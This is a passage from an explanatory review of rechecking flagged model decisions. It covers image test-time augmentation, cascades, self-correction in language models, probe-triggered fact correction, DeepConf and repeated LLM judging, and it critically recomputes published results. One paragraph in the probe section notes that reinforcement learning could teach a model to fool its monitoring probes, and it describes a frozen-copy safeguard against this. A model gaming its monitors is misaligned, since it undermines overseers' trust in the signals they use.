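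Including the original image in the average is a simple precaution. When there was one altered copy, this reduced a small network's loss on bowel tissue from 37.0 points to 8.6. With ten or more copies, the altered images dominate the average, so the benefit shrinks.

Slightly altered networks can also repeat one another's mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that when a prediction was wrong, an average of 42% of the altered copies changed the label. That rate is enough to flag an error, but a majority vote would keep the wrong label because the other 58% of copies repeat it.

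### Rechecking only the uncertain images

Test-time augmentation takes less computing time if the system stops once the answer looks clear. *Adaptive Test-Time Augmentation for Low-Power CPU* (Mocerino, Rizzo and colleagues, 2021) describes AdapTTA, which runs the network on one crop at a time and averages the probabilities so far. It stops when the gap between the two highest averages exceeds 0.8, or when it runs out of crops.

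Suppose the first crop gives "tabby" 60% and "lynx" 30%. The gap of 0.3 is too small, so AdapTTA runs a second crop, which gives 97% and 1%. The averages are now 78.5% and 15.5%. The gap of 0.63 is still too small, so AdapTTA runs a third crop. An image with a gap of 0.85 on the first crop needs no recheck.

Mocerino and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with two versions of MobileNet, a network designed for phones and other small devices:

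| Network | Maximum crops | Accuracy gain from using all crops | Accuracy gain with AdapTTA | Average crops AdapTTA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 2.7 points | 2.7 points | 2.81 |
| MobileNetV1 | 10 | 3.1 points | 3.1 points | 4.57 |
| MobileNetV2 | 5 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | 3.37 |
| MobileNetV2 | 10 | 2.9 points | 2.9 points | 6.26 |

AdapTTA kept the whole accuracy gain and, on a low-power processor, ran 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as processing every crop in turn. In this test, selecting images this way saved time but didn't make the recheck more accurate.

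The results also show that predictions on the ten crops are far from independent. MobileNetV1 was right on 70.0% of images with one crop and 73.1% with ten. Three independent evaluators with the same single-crop accuracy would reach at least 78.4% by voting.

A second photograph from another angle contains evidence missing from every crop of the first, such as the label on the back of a bottle. Ozturk, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Intelligent Multi-View Test Time Augmentation*, recorded which extra angle usually gave the least uncertain prediction for each class. When a test image's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, their system looked up the best angle for the predicted class, ran the network on a photograph from that angle and averaged the two sets of probabilities.

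This choice of angle depends on the first answer. If the network mistakes a mug for a bowl, the system chooses the angle that works best for bowls, and that angle may hide the mug's handle. The first mistake can therefore bias the recheck even though the photograph is new.

One network classified photographs of everyday objects with 72.8% accuracy from the front view alone. Rechecking only the more uncertain images raised accuracy to 74.2%, but rechecking every image gave the lowest accuracy of any threshold, below that of the front view alone. This supports selecting which decisions to recheck, because here selection prevented a loss of accuracy as well as saving effort. However, the recheck was triggered by uncertainty in the output, not by a measurement of internal features.

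The gain is a best case because Ozturk and colleagues tried 11 thresholds on the test images and reported the best one. The highest threshold triggers no rechecks, so the best result should be no worse than the result from the front view alone. The published percentages are consistent with 500 test images, in which case the improvement would be seven more correctly classified images. Choosing thresholds this way also affects the average gain of 1.73 points across three datasets and three kinds of network.

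### Repeating the computation without interference

A recheck can also help by undoing a shortcut in the first computation. Zhao, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Superposed Inference for Hyperdimensional Computing*, test this with a classifier that isn't a standard deep network. It uses a fixed random calculation to turn each input into a very long vector, in this case 10,000 numbers, and compares the vector with a learned prototype for each class. Encoding the inputs takes most of the time, so their system, SupHDC, encodes several together:

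1. It scrambles each input in a different way, by reordering its numbers and flipping some of their signs.
2. It adds the scrambled inputs together and encodes the sum once.
3. It uses a separate set of prototypes for each position in the group to get one prediction per input.
4. It takes the 20% of predictions with the smallest margins, encodes those inputs separately and replaces their labels with the new ones.

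Mixing inputs makes them interfere with one another, and encoding each input separately removes this interference. When the two answers conflict, the one from the separate encoding always replaces the one from the mixture, which is reasonable because it comes from the same input without the interference.

The margin is a sensible trigger here because limited interference can flip only predictions with small margins. If interference changes each class's score by at most 0.02, it can change the gap between two classes by at most 0.04, so a prediction with a margin of 0.05 is safe, while one with a margin of 0.03 might flip. Interference varies between inputs, so rechecking a fixed 20% doesn't guarantee that the rest are safe.

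These are the averages over ten datasets, with the speed calculated from the number of arithmetic operations:

| Inputs encoded together | Accuracy before recheck | Accuracy after rechecking 20% | Speed before recheck | Speed after recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary classifier) | 84.39% | – | 1.00× | – |
| 2 | 83.30% | 84.76% | 1.92× | 1.39× |
| 3 | 80.17% | 83.22% | 2.78× | 1.78× |
| 4 | 77.27% | 81.71% | 3.58× | 2.08× |

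With two inputs, accuracy after the recheck was 0.37 points higher than the ordinary classifier's, but the standard error was 0.42. With four inputs, the recheck recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, and classification was still twice as fast as with the ordinary classifier. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-cost computer, the recheck reduced the measured speed for four inputs from 3.36 to 2.01 times the ordinary classifier's and cut the accuracy loss on the four datasets tested there from 6.7 points to 2.3.

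Zhao and colleagues also measured what share of the errors the trigger selected on a few representative datasets. The fifth of predictions with the smallest margins contained about 67% of the errors when there were two inputs and 54% when there were four. A random fifth would contain about 20%.

Rechecking a wrong prediction didn't always correct it. If those shares hold across all ten datasets, 20 of every 100 predictions made with two inputs per group would be rechecked, and about 11 of those 20 would be wrong. The recheck added only about 1.5 correct answers. With four inputs per group, about 12 of the 20 would be wrong, and the recheck added about 4.4 correct answers. The ordinary classifier is wrong on nearly 16% of inputs, and a clean rerun repeats most of those mistakes, so the recheck mainly corrects errors that the interference caused.

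A recheck could help a deep network in the same way only if the network's first run took a similar shortcut. For example, a system could run the network with low-precision arithmetic, then repeat decisions made by a narrow margin at full precision. If the first run already used the full computation, there is nothing more exact to switch to.

### Passing the decision to a larger network

A *cascade* runs a small network first and passes some inputs to a larger one. The larger network may have learned features that the small one lacks, and its answer normally replaces the small network's. Wu and colleagues suggest using their detector in a cascade, but they did not test it.

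Most cascades pass on the inputs with the lowest softmax confidence. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, show that the best rule depends on both networks. If running the second network has a cost *c*, measured on the same scale as accuracy, the cascade should use it when

P(second network is right) − P(first network is right) > *c*

This is the earlier break-even rule for a correct answer worth 1, since the left side equals *qr* − (1 − *q*)*b*.

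Confidence in the first answer is only half of this comparison, which also depends on how likely the second network is to be right. Suppose the first network has a 40% chance of being right about a photograph of a boat and a 60% chance for a photograph of a dog. The second network specialises in dogs, so its chances are 20% for the boat and 95% for the dog. A rule based on confidence would send the boat to the second network first and lose 20 percentage points of expected accuracy on that photograph, while sending the dog would gain 35.

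Low confidence is enough to choose which inputs to recheck when the second network is equally reliable on every input, because the inputs with the least reliable first answers then have the most to gain. It can also be enough when the second network's reliability varies, as long as ranking inputs by low confidence gives the same order as ranking them by expected gain. This often happens when the second network is a better generalist.

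Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the dog example on ImageNet, using a small general network followed by a larger one. When the larger network had also trained on every class, comparing the two networks' confidence gave little advantage over using the first one's alone. When it had trained on all the dog images but only 2% or 4% of the others, using the first network's confidence alone sent it many images it couldn't classify, and comparing the two worked much better. But the comparison isn't practical for deciding when to recheck, because it requires running the second network on every input.

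A practical system has to predict whether the second network will be right. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small extra network to do this from the first network's output probabilities. One version learned from examples labelled 1 if only the second network was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. This is close to learning directly which decisions a recheck would repair or damage.

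These learned rules did better than confidence alone in three situations:

- **Specialist second network.** The rule learned to pass on mainly dog images.
- **Noisy labels.** The researchers gave random training labels to 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Neither network could learn those classes, so the rule learned not to waste rechecks on them.
- **A change in how common the classes are.** Some classes had 500 training images and others had 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger network coped better with the rarer classes, so the rule passed on more of those images.

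When labels are noisy, a monitor of internal support can correctly flag a decision that a recheck can't fix. The first network may well have weak features for a class it couldn't learn, but rechecking with a second network won't help if that network couldn't learn the class either.

When the second network had trained on 8% of the non-dog images, its advantage was harder to predict, and one learned rule worked well on its training data but not on new images. When the second network's mistakes are unpredictable, ordinary confidence may work as well as any other guide. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) addresses the same problem by basing the decision on estimated confidence in both the current network and the next one.

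### A second sensor or a person

A different sensor can provide evidence that the first didn't record. Wu and colleagues suggest that a car could use lidar, which measures distance with laser light, when its camera network is unsure whether an object is ahead. A shadow that looks like an obstacle to the camera would not produce the same distance reading as a real one. But both sensors can fail in heavy rain, so using separate sensors doesn't guarantee independent mistakes.

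The rule for handling conflicts between sensors matters especially here. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an object, it will miss fewer obstacles but brake unnecessarily more often. If it brakes only when both detect one, it will miss more obstacles but brake unnecessarily less often. A majority rule would need a third source.

A person can use knowledge that the network lacks and ask for more evidence, such as another scan. The system would normally use the person's answer. To keep that answer independent, the system could hide the network's label until the person has made a first judgement, since someone who has already read "snake" may see one more easily.

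Perfect specialists would get all 1,125 flagged decisions right, raising overall accuracy from 88.9% to 98.8%. Wu and colleagues projected 98.4%, but that is the accuracy of the unflagged decisions alone, of which 3,814 out of 3,875 were right.

Most of this projected gain comes from the flags. If perfect specialists instead checked 1,125 randomly chosen images, they would find about 125 errors and raise accuracy to only 91.4%.

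Less accurate specialists would achieve less. If their answer always replaces the network's, overall accuracy is (3,814 + 1,125*a*) / 5,000, where *a* is their accuracy on the flagged images:

| Specialists' accuracy on flagged images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 56% | 88.9%, the same as the network alone |
| 80% | 94.3% |
| 90% | 96.5% |
| 100% | 98.8% |

The break-even point is 56% because the network was already right on 630 of the 1,125 flagged images. A larger backup network would also have to beat the original network's accuracy on the flagged images to improve the results. Its accuracy on those images may be well below its overall accuracy if both networks tend to misclassify the same images.

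Even careful specialists would probably not reach 100% accuracy on ImageNet. Shanmugam and colleagues point out that some of its photographs contain objects from two classes, such as a piano and a trombone, but only one label counts as correct. A specialist could therefore name an object that is in the picture and still be marked wrong.

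## Does rechecking flagged answers make language models more reliable?

Rechecking is easier with a language model than with an image classifier, because asking the same question again often produces a different answer. But the second answer comes from the same weights and usually the same information, so there is no general reason to expect it to be better.

### Repairing disputed answers

Arana and colleagues tested a whole loop. Whenever a model's five answers to a prompt disagreed, they asked again with an instruction to reason step by step, and the new answer replaced the majority answer. They compared this policy with repairing nothing and with repairing everything:

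| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.6% | – |
| Repair only if the five answers disagree | 92.3% | 737,865 |
| Repair everything | 100.0% | 951,624 |

They conclude that triggered repair achieves most of the improvement with 22.5% fewer tokens. Repairing an equally large random selection helped only a little.

The reported accuracies are suspicious because they are exactly what a repair rate of 100% and a damage rate of 0% would produce. If a recheck repaired all 61 errors among the disputed answers and damaged none of the correct ones, 480 of the 520 answers would be right, or 92.3%. If it also repaired the 40 errors among the unanimous answers, accuracy would be 100%.

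A real recheck is unlikely to work that well. GPT-4o mini started with 60% accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and Claude Haiku with 64%. Across the four models, 59 of 200 multiple-choice answers were wrong, and step-by-step reasoning would have had to correct every one at the first attempt. Arana and colleagues attribute the 100% to the inclusion of easy settings, such as mathematics problems for the stronger models, but an average can reach 100% only if the harder settings do too. Perhaps the calculation counted each repaired answer as correct instead of grading it. Either way, these figures aren't good evidence of how often step-by-step repair works.

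If the experiment assumes that every repair succeeds, it measures only how well the trigger finds errors. A random selection of 99 cases would contain about 19 errors, and repairing them all would raise accuracy to 84.3%. The difference between 84.3% and 92.3% shows that disagreement finds errors, which the error rates had already shown.

The token counts have a different problem, which is that the total for repairing everything includes five initial answers that such a system doesn't need. Repairing everything took 213,759 more tokens than triggered repair and involved 421 more repairs, or about 508 tokens each. If all repairs use about the same number, repairing all 520 cases takes about 264,000 tokens, and the five initial answers take the remaining 688,000. A system without those answers could ask each question once, step by step, which would use about a third as many tokens as triggered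 repair and, by the paper's figures, be more accurate.

Arana and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes two effects. The first answers came from a prompt without the step-by-step instruction, so part of the gain may come from better prompting rather than from choosing the right cases. A controlled comparison would use the step-by-step prompt from the start. It would compare a majority vote over all questions, triggered rechecks, and rechecks of a random selection, using the same number of tokens for each. Researchers would grade every new answer and count how many answers became right and how many became wrong, separately for disputed and unanimous cases.

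### Correcting doubtful claims with probes

A long answer can contain dozens of factual claims, only some of them false, so rechecking the whole answer is wasteful. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use probes to find the doubtful claims inside an answer. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, and are therefore testing their own method. Their system runs on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google:

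1. A probe reads the model's activity at each token and marks stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
2. A second probe estimates the chance that each claim is false, and the system flags claims above a threshold of 0.7.
3. In a separate context, the model reconsiders the flagged claim. It can maintain, retract or correct it, and it writes a sentence to match.
4. The model does this 32 times. The system takes the most common choice, and another probe picks the best of the sentences that follow it.
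5. The system inserts that sentence into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

They also trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded retractions and corrections that the probes in step 4 scored highly. On questions that call for long factual answers, the full system reduced false claims by 58%:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without any help | 10 |
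| Inserted corrections lead to fewer false claims later in the answer | 35 |
| The system corrects or retracts flagged claims | 13 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from text that the model writes after a correction. Correcting a date, for example, keeps the model from basing later claims on the wrong one. Corrections may also make the model more cautious. The average number of claims per answer fell from 63.6 to 59.1, so the model may have left out some claims that it would have got wrong.

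The trigger was fairly precise but missed a lot. About 85% of the flagged claims were false, and the monitor caught 56% of all false claims. The next figures show what happened to every 100 false claims that the trained model wrote:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| The monitor missed the claim | 44 |
| The recheck corrected it | 12 |
| The recheck retracted it | 20 |
| The recheck handled it badly | 24 |

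Rechecking repaired 22% of flagged errors, counting only corrections as repairs. It led to retractions more often, for 36% of them. That makes sense when a recheck adds no new facts, because a model that hasn't learned a date can withdraw a wrong answer but can't supply the right one.

The recheck probably also made some correct claims false. For every 100 false claims by the original model, about 55 remain after training and the effect on later text. At the rates above, the monitor would catch 31 of these and the recheck would correct or retract 18, yet the reported net reduction is only about 13. With 85% precision, the monitor would also flag about five correct claims. The recheck could have made these false, which would explain the difference.

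It's harder to say how much of the 58% reduction is due to the trigger. Ten points come from training and require no flags while the model answers. The other 48 depend on flags, but also on the quality of the recheck, the 32 attempts and the training. The original Gemma, with the monitor and inserted corrections but no extra training, made about 31% fewer false claims, so about half of the total gain is available without training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the same work, attributes 24.9 points of the reduction in that untrained version to the effect on later text.

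None of these comparisons shows how much the probes' choice of claims matters. Researchers could test this by inserting the same number of corrections or warnings at randomly chosen claims. If random warnings also made Gemma more careful, much of the 35-point effect would depend little on the probes' accuracy.

The evidence is better that the internal signal helps to choose between corrections. With 256 attempts per claim, choosing by probe resolved nearly 15 percentage points more false claims than choosing by Gemma's own ratings of its attempts from 1 to 10. Gemma's activity evidently contains information that its written ratings don't reflect. But the probes learned from examples labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, while Gemma rated its attempts without such training, so some of the improvement may come from those labels.

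The stronger model that labeled data for the probes also graded the final answers, using the same prompts and tools. Any systematic mistake in its labels would affect both the probes and the test, although Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand. They report that repeated or severe corrections occasionally caused the rest of an answer to degenerate.

The training could have taught the model to fool the probes. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. After training, these probes selected corrections about equally well from the activity of the trained model and the frozen copy. This result is encouraging, but it covers only 360 training steps and only the probes that grade corrections. The training never rewarded or penalised the scores of the probes that raise the flags.

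### Asking a model to check itself

In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model reviews its answer without outside feedback. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models frequently failed to improve their reasoning this way. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) recounts a similar result, in which models often did worse after criticising and revising their answers.

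Some earlier successes relied on a grader that told the model when its answer was wrong. Suppose a model guesses on a question with four options and must pick a new option after each wrong answer. It will be right by the fourth attempt even if it knows nothing about the subject. The damage rate will also be zero, because the model never revises a correct answer.

More recent results are less uniformly negative. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five recent models to reconsider every answer on several tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy or score improved on every task. The published outcomes also give the repair and damage rates, shown here in that order:

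| Model | SAT | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 12% / 35% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 20% / 38% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 1% | 11% / 8% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / 1% | 27% / 23% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 25% / 3% | 16% / 27% |

(BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks and HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam, contains expert-level questions. The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the first two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE.)

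Solving a SAT problem means finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Checking the values is easy, even though finding them can be very hard. For example, if a model answers that A is true and C is false for the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", substituting these values shows that the second part fails, and making C true fixes it. A correct answer passes the same check, which leaves little reason to change it. This probably explains why the damage rates are so low.

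On HLE, by contrast, Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, although it abandoned 77% of its correct answers. This was possible because it had few correct answers to lose. The repair rates aren't evidence that the models recognised their mistakes. If a question has five options and the first answer is wrong, switching to another option at random is right 25% of the time, which is higher than any model's repair rate here.

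Rechecking every answer lowered Claude Haiku's accuracy on the BBEH multiple-choice questions from 35.0% to 34.5%. Given how often rechecking repaired wrong answers and damaged right ones, it raises expected accuracy only for answers with more than about a 66% chance of being wrong, and 65% of all Haiku's answers were wrong. A trigger that selected the riskier answers could turn this small loss into a gain, provided that the repair and damage rates on those answers were no worse. Stav and colleagues did not test such a trigger.

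They also compared the revised answers with a single first answer, which uses fewer tokens. Their results therefore don't show that a review works better than using the extra tokens to generate several answers and take a vote. They left such alternatives for future work.

A model can also revise too often. In Codenames, a word game where players give one-word clues that each point to several target words, Claude Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. A developer can spot this problem without knowing the right answers, because a recheck that changes nearly every decision isn't separating good decisions from bad ones.

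### Are a strong model's mistakes harder to repair?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three models on 500 mathematics problems each. GPT-3.5, which was 66% accurate, corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside help, while DeepSeek, which was 94% accurate, corrected 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct.

The idea is plausible, because a careless slip is easier to repair than a false belief. But 94% accuracy on 500 problems leaves only about 30 errors, so DeepSeek's rate corresponds to about five repairs. The 95% interval for five out of 30 runs from about 6% to 35%, which includes GPT-3.5's rate. Stav and colleagues' results are also inconclusive. Gemini Pro, by far the most accurate model on BBEH, repaired the smallest share of its errors on open-ended questions (9%) but the second-largest share on multiple-choice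 ones.

Li also found that hints about where an error was made correction worse for all three models. A monitor that marks a suspicious step and asks the model to fix it could have the same effect, so developers should compare such a prompt with a plain request to try again before using it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also found that most models corrected errors more readily when the errors appeared to come from someone else than when they were in the model's own text. On one set of school mathematics problems, errors that appeared to come from someone else prompted 179.5% more correction markers, which are words that signal a change of course. Adding such a marker after a model's own error reduced the gap in correction between the two kinds of error by 89.3% on average. It also raised average accuracy by 156%, a relative increase that would turn an accuracy of 20% into about 51%.

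This suggests that some failures to self-correct come from models continuing their own text rather than from missing knowledge. A monitor could therefore insert a correction marker when support weakens. But a marker after a correct step could lead the model to change that step, so a test of this idea would also have to measure the errors that false alarms cause.

### Rechecks with new evidence

A recheck can draw on information from outside the model, by searching for a source, running a piece of code or passing the question to another model. If a model has made up a chess player's birthplace, it won't find the right city by rereading its sentence, but it might by searching for a source.

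Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a recheck of this kind in *Emotion Understanding in Streaming Video with Trajectory-Aware Reliability*. Their system, TRACE, labels a speaker's emotion while the person is still talking. A small language model processes the audio and updates its label about once a second. A separate network uses the model's confidence and the changes in its predictions to estimate whether the label is wrong and whether a recheck would correct it. A larger model does the recheck and also receives the video, the words and the previous clip.

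On 790 validation clips, the researchers counted how often the first model's label changed and what the recheck did. The repair and damage rates below follow from their counts:

| Label changes | Clips | First label correct | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 467 | 72.6% | 31% | 8% |
| 1 | 222 | 38.3% | 54% | 22% |
| 2 | 72 | 44.4% | 55% | 16% |
| 3 | 29 | 24.1% | 41% | 29% |

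Clips with unstable labels contained more errors, and the recheck corrected a larger share of them. Rechecking only the 323 clips whose label changed at least once would add a net 79 correct labels, compared with 93 from rechecking all 790. This is direct evidence that instability can identify decisions worth rechecking, but the instability is in the output as more audio arrives, not in the features inside the network.

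The complete system gave similar results on 815 test clips:

| Policy | Share rechecked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No recheck | 0% | 59.7% |
| TRACE | 55.6% | 69.5% |
| Recheck everything | 100% | 70.2% |
| Recheck exactly the errors that it would repair | 16.5% | 75.5% |

The trigger worked better than rechecking a random 55.6% of clips, which would give an accuracy of about 65.5%. But it fell far short of the ideal trigger in the last row, which would recheck less than a third as many clips and avoid all the damage. That trigger requires knowing the right labels.

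In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues triggered rechecks using the model's latest confidence instead of the history of predictions. Accuracy was 68.0% with 64.7% of clips rechecked, compared with 68.8% accuracy and 55.7% of clips rechecked when using the history. The accuracy difference is only about seven clips, but using the history also avoided about 73 rechecks.

Much of the recheck's benefit came from the new evidence. The larger model was right on 62.5% of clips when it received only the current clip and 70.2% when it also received the previous one. Adding the following clip lowered accuracy to 68.8%. These tests all use scenes from the television series *Friends*, where an earlier line often explains a reaction, so context may help less in other kinds of video.

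The trigger also responded to worse audio. Adding background noise lowered the first model's accuracy from 59.9% to 53.6%. TRACE rechecked 68.2% of the noisy clips and reached a final accuracy of 64.7%.

Comparing these repair rates with those from self-correction doesn't show how much new evidence helps, because the models and tasks differ. A fair test would flag the same answers, use the same amount of computation on each and vary only whether the recheck receives new evidence. For SAT problems, new evidence would probably add little, because the formula already contains everything needed to check an answer.

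### Sampling more answers and ignoring weak ones

A system can also respond to uncertainty by drawing more answers. Majority voting draws extra answers for every question, with quickly diminishing returns. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports that voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. This required 511 extra solutions per problem and 100 million extra tokens.

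The paper proposes DeepConf, which uses the model's confidence within each solution to decide which solutions to keep. At each token, DeepConf takes the *k* most likely candidates and calculates

*cₜ* = −(1/*k*) Σ*ⱼ* log *pₜ*⁽*ʲ*⁾

where *pₜ*⁽*ʲ*⁾ is the probability of candidate *j*. The value is high when one candidate takes nearly all the probability, because the others then have very small probabilities with large negative logarithms. With two candidates at 99% and 1%, it is 2.31. With both at 50%, it is 0.69.

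DeepConf then averages this value over a sliding window of tokens and can use the lowest average as the trigger score for the whole solution. A single weak passage can therefore lower the score of an otherwise confident solution. The system either drops the weakest solutions or gives them less weight in the vote. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 with a confidence of 1.0 each, and two give 15 with a confidence of 2.0 each. A plain vote chooses 12 by three to two, but the weighted vote chooses 15 by four to three.

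DeepConf can filter solutions after the model has finished them or stop weak ones while the model is still writing. When it filters finished solutions, it uses nearly the same compute as a plain majority vote over those solutions, because calculating the confidence adds little. When it stops solutions early, the fair baseline is a majority vote with the same number of tokens. *Deep Think with Confidence* reports better performance than majority voting with significantly fewer tokens, averaged over 64 repetitions of each setting. A method that is more accurate with fewer tokens would normally also win at equal compute, because matching its token count would leave the majority vote with fewer solutions to count, which rarely improves the result.

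DeepConf's gains may not come from the confidence measure itself. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) raises the possibility that DeepConf's score mostly reflects how long a solution is. A longer solution has more windows, so it is more likely to contain one with low confidence. If each window had an independent 5% chance of falling below the threshold, a solution with ten windows would fail 40% of the time and one with 40 windows 87% of the time. Real windows overlap, so the effect is smaller. If wrong solutions also tend to be longer, length alone could identify many of them. A useful baseline would drop the longest solutions and leave the voting unchanged.

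The window's size also has to suit the task. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) tests DeepConf with a window of 64 tokens instead of the original 2,048, because its test problems have much shorter solutions. If a solution is shorter than the window, the lowest window average is the average over the whole solution, so a brief low-confidence passage no longer stands out.

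DeepConf chooses among independent attempts, so it doesn't ask the model to find its own mistake. This avoids the damage caused by needless revision. But if most of the confident solutions rest on the same misconception, giving them more weight makes the wrong answer harder to outvote.

### Judging the same answer repeatedly

A language model can also serve as a judge that accepts an answer or sends it back. Because the judge's verdict can vary too, Garg, Cheezum and colleagues (2026), in *JAF*, suggest judging each answer several times. An answer accepted in nine of ten runs has an acceptance share of 0.9. Answers with low shares go to a person or receive further analysis.

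The acceptance share is a form of decision stability, but it measures the judge rather than the model that wrote the answer. With only ten runs per batch, an answer the judge would accept half the time could easily get a share of 0.3 in one batch and 0.7 in another.

JAF varies the runs by giving the judge different related cases alongside the answer. Garg and colleagues at the security company Averlon tested this on 315 computers and other cloud resources with risky settings. The model had to identify which software needed each setting. With each answer, the judge also received eight other cases with their answers, including four that named some of the same software. The judge could then detect inconsistencies, such as a backup program marked as needing a permission on one machine but not on another.

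When the judge sent an answer back, the model revised it using the judge's criticism. In the baseline, the judge saw only the answer under review. After five rounds, answers revised with JAF had higher and less variable acceptance shares than those from the baseline. The baseline's shares improved after ten rounds but still varied widely.

This comparison gave both methods the same number of rounds but not the same amount of computation. If the cases are of similar length, a JAF judge reads about nine times as much material per verdict as an isolated judge. The baseline's isolated judge would then read less in ten rounds than the JAF judge would in five. With the same compute as JAF, the isolated judge could have reviewed each answer many more times, or the model could have written several answers for the judge to compare.

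The measure of success also favours JAF. The test had no independent answer key, and the same model wrote the answers, judged them and evaluated the results. During the final evaluation, the model was also shown related cases, as it is in JAF. Since this evaluation checked for agreement between related cases, answers revised to agree with each other would score well even if their shared conclusion was wrong.

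Repeated judging is particularly poor at catching stable errors. If a judge wrongly accepted bad answers 30% of the time and its verdicts were independent, requiring three acceptances in a row would let through only 2.7% of them. But if the judge is prone to the same error that produced an answer, it may accept that answer every time. The stricter rule also rejects more correct answers. If the judge accepts each correct answer 80% of the time, only 51% would pass three independent reviews, and every rejection would give the model another chance to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.
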